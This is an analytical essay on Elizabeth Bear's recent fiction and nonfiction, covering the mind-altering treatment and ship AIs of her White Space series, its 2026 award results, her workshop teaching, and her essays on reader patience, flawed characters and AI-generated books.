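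The treatment, called rightminding, deliberately adjusts brain chemistry and emotion. Most characters use it daily to sleep, calm down or stay alert, and let an AI manage the dose. Bear had been trying out the idea in stories for ten or twelve years. She defends it by pointing to changes in psychiatric drugs. Those of the 1920s mostly sedated people, so the horror of mind-altering drugs in novels like *Brave New World* made sense then. Today's drugs, she argues, often leave people better able to run their own lives. Jens makes the same case to a shocked passenger from the generation ship, saying that rightminding "makes me more myself".

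I find that persuasive for a patient who asks for help.

It works less well for an offender whom the Judiciary treats to make him behave, or for a society that has dulled its own appetite for rank and power. According to PopMatters, consent is a founding principle of the Synarche. But consent means less when earlier treatment has shaped the person who gives it. The shoggoths raise the same problem, because their makers built them to want orders. Bear recognizes the problem. She told Thornton that rightminding can serve as "a tool of social control, or domestic abuse", and she describes *Ancestral Night* as a book that argues with itself about social and personal control.

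Bear told Locus that three groups of readers and critics hated *Ancestral Night*. Some thought it a bleak dystopia about mind control, some thought it utopian propaganda, and others disliked long philosophical passages in a woman's voice. Bear says readers split about evenly between the first two views, so she must be "splitting the difference just about right". An even split does show that the novel supports both readings, but it doesn't show that either group is wrong, and her own remark about abuse gives the first group a decent case. Prejudice may well play a part in the third complaint, though some readers would find the speeches long whoever made them. Publishers Weekly gave the novel a starred review, which Simon & Schuster quotes, and recommended it to people who like political speculation.

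### Ship minds and a shared past

Singer, like Connla, is Haimey's business partner rather than part of the ship's equipment. Other AIs keep the accounts of public service, advise the government and look after people's body chemistry. They can also fall ill. In *Machine*, a generation ship's AI has had something like a mental breakdown during centuries of watching over frozen passengers. In *Book Launch Week Means You Hear From Me Often* (2025), Bear listed a "bitchy, misanthropic space ship who probably has a point" among the attractions of *The Folded Sky*. In interviews she has talked more about the work the AIs do than about their legal rights.

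Bear did not want AIs in charge, and she thought it too easy that AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels make many of the decisions because they have more processing power. She told Thornton that an AI with a goal will find a way to reach it, and may take shortcuts that humans find "unsurvivable or reprehensible". The Synarche's mixture of AIs, enthusiasts and ordinary opinion seems to be her precaution against that. The villains are pirates whose hatred of AI goes much further than her caution.

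Bear was already writing *Ancestral Night* when she realised that it shared a backstory with her Jacob's Ladder novels, *Dust*, *Chill* and *Grail*, though neither series is a sequel to the other. In that backstory, ecological collapse almost wipes out humanity, and the rich leave Earth in generation ships. The people they abandon decide to repair things, starting with their own minds, and make sure everyone has food and a place to sleep. The Jacob's Ladder books, which Bear calls "gothic Arthuriana in space", follow one of the ships, now a wreck in orbit around a strange star. They read like fantasy, with warring "angels" that are parts of the ship's AI.

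Bear told PopMatters that she felt "kind of bad" about this history, because near-extinction was the only way she could imagine humanity growing up. The history is hard to reconcile with her hope that the Synarche will get readers thinking about better government now, because if people need a catastrophe and altered brains before they can run such a system, today's readers can't copy much of it.

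### The 2026 awards

White Space was a finalist for the 2026 Hugo Award for Best Series. In *A day late and a dollar short* (2026), Bear noted that this was her third Hugo nomination for fiction and her first in almost twenty years. John Scalzi's *Old Man's War* won on 30 August, and White Space came fourth of six.

White Space nearly missed the ballot and could easily have finished lower. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards* (2026), the report of that year's Worldcon, records 52 nominations for the series, which put it in eighth place. It became a finalist because the administrators ruled out two series above it, Mary Robinette Kowal's Lady Astronaut and Nghi Vo's Singing Hills Cycle, for having too few words. In the final vote, 143 of 1,579 voters put White Space first, the fewest for any finalist.

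White Space still finished fourth because Hugo voters rank the finalists, and the administrators recount the ballots for each place after removing the series that have already placed. It did better as a lower choice, and beat Max Gladstone's Craft Wars by 472 votes to 470 in the count for fourth place.

*The Folded Sky* was a finalist for the 2026 Locus Award for science fiction novel, which went to Nnedi Okorafor's *Death of the Author*. Reactor's *Here Are the Winners of the 2026 Locus Awards* (2026) lists the other finalists alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how Bear's novel placed.

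### Other recent fiction

*Angel Maker*, the second full-length Karen Memory novel, came out on 2 September 2025, ten years after the first. Karen and her partner Priya sign on as stunt riders for an early motion picture about a Wild West show and a rogue machine called Cowboy. Someone murders two men, the police arrest Priya and Cowboy, and Karen has to clear them while saving a wild stallion from a deadly stunt. Bear said in *The long-awaited full-length sequel to Karen Memory!* (2025) that she had started the book almost ten years earlier.

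Tor published the first novel, but *Angel Maker* came from Sobbing Squonk Press in Glastonbury, Connecticut. In her announcements, Bear does not identify the press's owner or explain why she changed publishers. The Encyclopedia lists one earlier Bear title from the press, a 2018 edition of *In the House of Aryaman, a Lonely Signal Burns*, so the press may belong to her or someone close to her. Bear names Lauren Hougen as the novel's editor. The book came out in paperback, e-book and audiobook, and two Massachusetts bookshops offered signed copies.

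Reactor published Bear's novelette "The Witch and the Wyrm" free online on 26 February 2025, and it was a Locus Award finalist. It is the third story about a character called Hacksilver, after one in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in 2020 and another that is free online, as Bear explained in *The Witch and the Wyrm* (2025). That October, the podcast Escape Pod released a two-part audio version of her 2023 novelette "Here Instead of There". *MIT Technology Review* published "You Do Your Own Time" behind a paywall on 12 June 2026, and Bear sent her subscribers a link that bypassed it. In *You Do Your Own Time at Technology Review* (2026), she called it a post-apocalyptic story of "heroic thought-criminal librarians and archivists, and beer".

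In July 2024 Bear was writing a fourth White Space novel, about a small group of surveyors stranded on an unexplored planet where mysterious technology is trying to kill them. The pirate Farweather and the law officer Goodlaw Cheeirilaq return. Fantastic Fiction lists the fourth book in the series as *Shipwreck Star* and dates it 2026. The title remains unconfirmed, since Simon & Schuster's series page still lists *The Folded Sky* as the latest volume and the headlines of Bear's newsletter up to 24 October 2026 mention no new novel.

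## Teaching and essays on craft and the book trade

Bear learned to write fiction in a workshop and has since taught at several. In 2020, Locus listed Viable Paradise, Clarion and Clarion West. Hieroglyph's *Steles of the Sky*, a page about her 2014 novel, adds Odyssey and a writers' session at the convention WisCon. Neither gives the years she taught. In her newsletter, Bear mentions Viable Paradise among the things that filled her autumns in both 2025 and 2026, so she was probably still teaching there.

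Clarion and Clarion West traditionally last six weeks. Students write new stories and criticise one another's, while professional writers and editors take turns teaching. Viable Paradise lasts one week, and students bring work they have already written. Peer criticism is central to all three, as it was to the Del Rey group that Bear credits with improving her own writing.

Bear seldom sells private lessons. In *Mentoring sessions*, sent out on 1 February 2026, she explained that unexpected expenses had left her short of cash until royalties arrived in April. For $500 she would edit and critique up to 7,000 words and then talk with the writer for an hour, or for ninety minutes by text chat. The conversation alone cost $250. She gave her qualifications as more than thirty books, a hundred short stories and hundreds of students.

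Some of her teaching is less formal. In *Does what it says on the tin!* (April 2021), she announced a free online talk for Anglia Ruskin University, in England, on surviving a creative life with one's emotional health "mostly intact". Gen Con's *Coffee Klatch with Elizabeth Bear* describes an hour-long conversation for up to nine people at the games convention's Writers Symposium.

Bear also speaks about the future to people outside publishing. Her biography at Early Bird Books lists talks at Google, MIT, the White House and the 100 Year Starship Project, an effort to prepare for interstellar travel that DARPA, the American military's research agency, helped to start. She told Locus that she had discussed strategic decision-making and better forms of government with professional futurists while she was working out the Synarche for her fiction. In 2008 she gave her papers to Northern Illinois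 University, where they are a resource for readers who want to study how she works.

### Author points

Most of Bear's recent essays have appeared in her newsletter, *Throw Another Bear in the Canoe*, which has free and paying subscribers. In *Author points* (2022), she describes an analogy she thought of about twenty years earlier. In it, anyone who starts a story, whether an editor, an agent or a commuter, gives the writer a certain amount of credit in the form of time to get them interested.

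Some readers start with more patience than others. They also give a book longer if they enjoyed the writer's last one or have heard good things about the new one. Their first contact with the story then adds to this balance of patience or reduces it. A beginner has no earlier books and nobody talking about them, so almost everything depends on the opening. Bear was in that position when she thought of the analogy, around 2002.

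*Hammered* opens with a gang boss, an overdose and a retired soldier with a metal arm, which gives a new reader plenty to be interested in. The Mumpsimus reviewer stayed interested to the last page but was furious that so little had been resolved. In Bear's terms, the novel had earned his time but asked too much of him at the end, and the next book would have to make up for it. The magical mare in the Eternal Sky books is a milder case. The characters take a long time, three hundred pages, to realize what she is, but a reader who already trusts Bear is more likely to assume that the delay has a purpose.

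The analogy is more useful for explaining a reader's reaction than for deciding how to respond to it as a writer. Some people hated the long philosophical passages in *Ancestral Night*, which Bear kept, while others presumably read the book for them. Patience depends partly on temperament, so the same page can put off one reader and attract another.

Readers' trust in an author doesn't carry over easily from one kind of book to another. In *Catharsis, Compulsion ... and Candor*, an interview on the fan forum SFF Chronicles, Bear said she would probably be selling more books if she had kept writing about Jenny Casey twice a year. But she writes what she feels driven to write, and Casey's story was done. Readers who loved Casey had some patience with Bear, but perhaps not enough for Norse myth, wolves and an alternate New Amsterdam.

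### Making a person out of a type

Bear looks for the "telling detail" in a character, a term she thinks the novelist John Gardner coined. She told Uncanny Magazine that it is a specific thing that reveals who somebody is and isn't simply part of the character type. For example, a writer describing a frazzled mother has to know what sets her apart from every other frazzled mother. The beads of Chalcedony, the war machine in "Tideline", are such a detail. Readers expect a war machine to have armour and weapons, and its loyalty is not very surprising, but an eye for how colours go together is particular to Chalcedony.

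Bear has applied the same idea to groups of people whom fiction tends to treat as types. *The Indispensable Prostitute* (2015), a guest essay for the blog A Dribble of Ink, accompanied *Karen Memory*, whose heroine works in a brothel. Westerns are full of prostitutes with hearts of gold, portrayed as good people in spite of their trade. Bear wanted a heroine who sold sex as a job and was not defined by it.

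Ten years earlier, in *Utilizing the Unexpected*, an essay for the web magazine Reflection's Edge, she had complained that everyone in science fiction and fantasy seemed to die at thirty. Mystery novels had mature heroes, while her own field preferred impetuous youths, usually straight and white. She advised writers to look beyond such characters, partly because an unusual protagonist enlivens a familiar setting. The response to Bear's heroine Jenny Casey, whose first two novels were already out, supports this. Reviewers found the implants and gangs familiar, but few had encountered a heroine of nearly fifty with Casey's history.

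Her other reason was commercial. "Diversity can sell a book," she wrote in 2005, when she thought publishers' old resistance was weakening. That looks too hopeful beside what she told *Publishers Weekly* in 2019, that queer characters and characters of colour had "suddenly" become marketable after years in which people saw them as a possible limit on her sales. The later account is probably the better guide to the market because it draws on fourteen more years of selling novels. In June 2025, the magazine *Clarkesworld* headlined its interview with her "STEM Lesbians in Space!", according to Liptak (2025) in *Table of Contents*.

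In *The Worm in the Apple* (2014), written for Locus, Bear argues that fantasy is good at making metaphors concrete. Her favourite example is the changing skies of her Eternal Sky books. People often say that an enemy lives in a different world, and in these books the enemy literally lives under a different sky, where the sun may move backwards.

### The defence of flawed characters

On 24 October 2026 Bear published *In Defense of Fucked-Up Characters*, which she calls a manifesto. It argues against the belief that fiction has a duty to be moral. In this view, showing bad behaviour amounts to approving of it, and a sympathetic character must be good or at least able to become good. Bear compares this belief to the Hays Code, the rules that kept gay characters and much else out of Hollywood films for decades.

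Bear defends ordinary failures more than monsters. She borrows the novelist Emma Bull's phrase "getting-by people" for those who are neither good nor evil and who hurt themselves and others because of old injuries they may not even know about. Some of them learn better, and when they don't, she says, the story has the structure of a tragedy. Most people make mistakes and hold some opinions they should not. Her main argument is that a literature of people who always choose well, an absolutism she calls cruel, leaves these readers out and makes them feel their own shortcomings more sharply.

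Burt Clay, the fisherman in "Shoggoths in Bloom", is one of the best examples in her fiction. He saves Harding's life and is horrified by the Nazis, yet he would not want Harding to marry his sister. Bear leaves this prejudice largely unchanged, where a more moralizing story would have cured him of it by the end, and he is more believable as a result. She has not always managed this, since Barbara Casey in *Hammered* is purely evil.

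The comparison with the Hays Code is too quick, though, as Bear's own earlier writing shows. *What is this nuance thing, what good is it* (2024) describes "Protagonist Syndrome", in which whatever the hero does is right because the hero did it. She believes the television thriller *24*, her example, made the public more willing to see torture as useful and acceptable for the good guys. If so, the people she opposes in the manifesto are right that stories can make bad conduct look acceptable, but they are wrong about the remedy. Bear would let characters behave badly without having the plot excuse it, and she praises the crime series *Justified* for making it obvious that viewers are not supposed to agree with many of its hero's choices.

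Her stories mostly pass this test. Harding gives up a weapon that might have stopped a war, and the ending offers no proof that he was right. Bear left enough unresolved for Pillsworth and Emrys to argue about the story in 2016. Dr. Jens in *Machine* doubts that anything in the world is purely good or bad, a doubt Bear says came from herself. But Bear also says she wants to read about people who are doing their absolute best, and she liked the television series *Fallout* partly because one decent character, Lucy MacLean, provides a standard for judging the others.

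Other writers have also discussed unsympathetic characters. *I Don't Know What a Sympathetic Character Is Anymore* (2022), an essay on Tor.com, is by a novelist who had lost count of how often readers called their characters unsympathetic. Those characters act out of fear, greed and impulse, and make bad choices when it would be simpler to own up. The novelist asks what "sympathetic" can mean if it excludes people like that. Charlie Jane Anders expresses a different preference in "I don't want to write about selfish or cruel heroes", published in the newsletter Happy Dancing. Anders was planning two new novels at the time and trying to understand the people in them. The preference applies only to Anders's own books, so it does not contradict Bear, who objects to a rule for everybody.

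Bear criticised grimdark, the bloody and cynical strain of fantasy that was fashionable in the early 2010s, though not out of squeamishness. In a footnote to *I Love a Good Tragedy as Much as the Next Guy* (2013), she ranks herself among the writers who do the worst things to their protagonists. She also complains there that lists of gritty fantasy leave out women, which lets people claim that realism requires female characters to be helpless victims. She replies that those people have not read enough military and social history. On the forum SFF Chronicles, one reader agreed with her that the grimdark outlook was adolescent and less accurate than its proponents believed, but blamed readers as much as writers. The same reader noticed that nobody seemed sure what counted as grimdark besides George R. R. Martin's work.

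### Letting people cooperate

In December 2020 Bear was trying to finish *The Origin of Storms*, the overdue last volume of the Lotus Kingdoms. She kept feeling that the characters should quarrel more as the climax approached, which is standard advice because conflict keeps readers turning pages. But she admitted in *December Book club!* (2020) that she did not have the heart for it. After the year everyone had just had, she wanted the characters to put their differences aside, take responsibility for what they had done and face the threat to their world together "like fucking grownups", so she decided to write it that way. She added that, after the previous four or five years, she wanted the same from everything she read, which might partly explain why she was enjoying so few books.

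This is compatible with the manifesto, though it may not seem so at first. A character has to have done something wrong before he can own up to it. The trilogy begins with a war between royal cousins, so its characters have plenty to answer for, and cooperating at the end is harder for them than it would be for a band of friends. Bear had used almost the same words about the backstory of *Ancestral Night* in her 2020 interview with Locus, though the people in that backstory rewired their brains to manage it.

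In the 2020 post, Bear was describing what she could stand to write that winter, and she did not claim that every climax should work this way. But her reason also applies to other books. When a large enough danger is coming, a quarrel that exists only to fill the chapters before it makes the characters look foolish to readers.

### Machine-made books and the value of a name

On 10 February 2026, Bear wrote in *In which I indulge myself in a little speculation* that scammers were using AI to flood Amazon and other shops with terrible books. She was "reasonably certain" that this would drive readers back to personal recommendations, to booksellers who hand customers their favourites, and to physical shops where people can browse.

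Her reasoning starts from the idea behind author points, that publishing has always depended on reputation. Someone who liked the last Ann Leckie novel buys the next one. A person who pays for a generated book and gives up after ten pages will never buy that "author" again, so scammers have no use for a reputation and need a constant supply of new names, hundreds of them, to use and discard. Bear compares these to the meaningless brand names on cheap gadgets in online stores. As buyers learn to distrust unfamiliar names, familiar ones become more valuable. She advises real people who like a book by another real person to tell a friend.

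She criticized the companies promoting the technology as a business model more harshly, calling them much bigger con artists. She returned to the subject eleven days later in "Mr. Ripley Goes to Washington", which her newsletter's archive page describes as an essay on politics, artificial intelligence, con artists and economics, with a little about art.

The flood of machine-made fiction continued into the autumn. *AI Slop Slop Slop* (2026), posted on the crime writers' blog SleuthSayers on 3 September, describes expensive werewolf romances advertised on Facebook that looked machine-made and had near-identical plots about a specially gifted heroine and a brutal betrayal. The post draws on one contributor's browsing and gives no sales figures, but it fits Bear's picture of a business that does not need satisfied customers.

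It also points to a gap in her argument. Those advertisements sell a plot and promise a "spicy bestseller", and a reader who clicks because she likes werewolves may never look at the author's name, so reputation protects only readers who shop by it. Bear's post is a forecast, as its title says, and it offers no figures on bookshop sales or on how readers find their books. Such figures would be needed to tell whether more readers began to shop by reputation in 2026.

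The part about physical shops is the weakest. Browsing lets a customer read those ten pages before paying, but online stores also offer free samples, and a trusted friend can recommend a book as easily by e-mail as in person. The day after her post, Bear herself began a series of short online book talks with the public library in Ashland, Massachusetts, which became a quarterly recommendation podcast. That June she interviewed the novelist Suzanne Palmer at an event for Odyssey Books.

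Her forecast also assumes that generated books stay bad enough for readers to give up on them. If the books improve, some readers will enjoy them and come back for more, and a machine-made pen name could then gain readers' trust. Until then, new writers suffer most, because strangers don't recognize a beginner's name. They don't recognize an experienced writer's pen name either when it is new, as Sarah Monette's Katherine Addison once was. Bear's prediction is therefore much better news for a novelist with thirty books, like her, than for the students she teaches.
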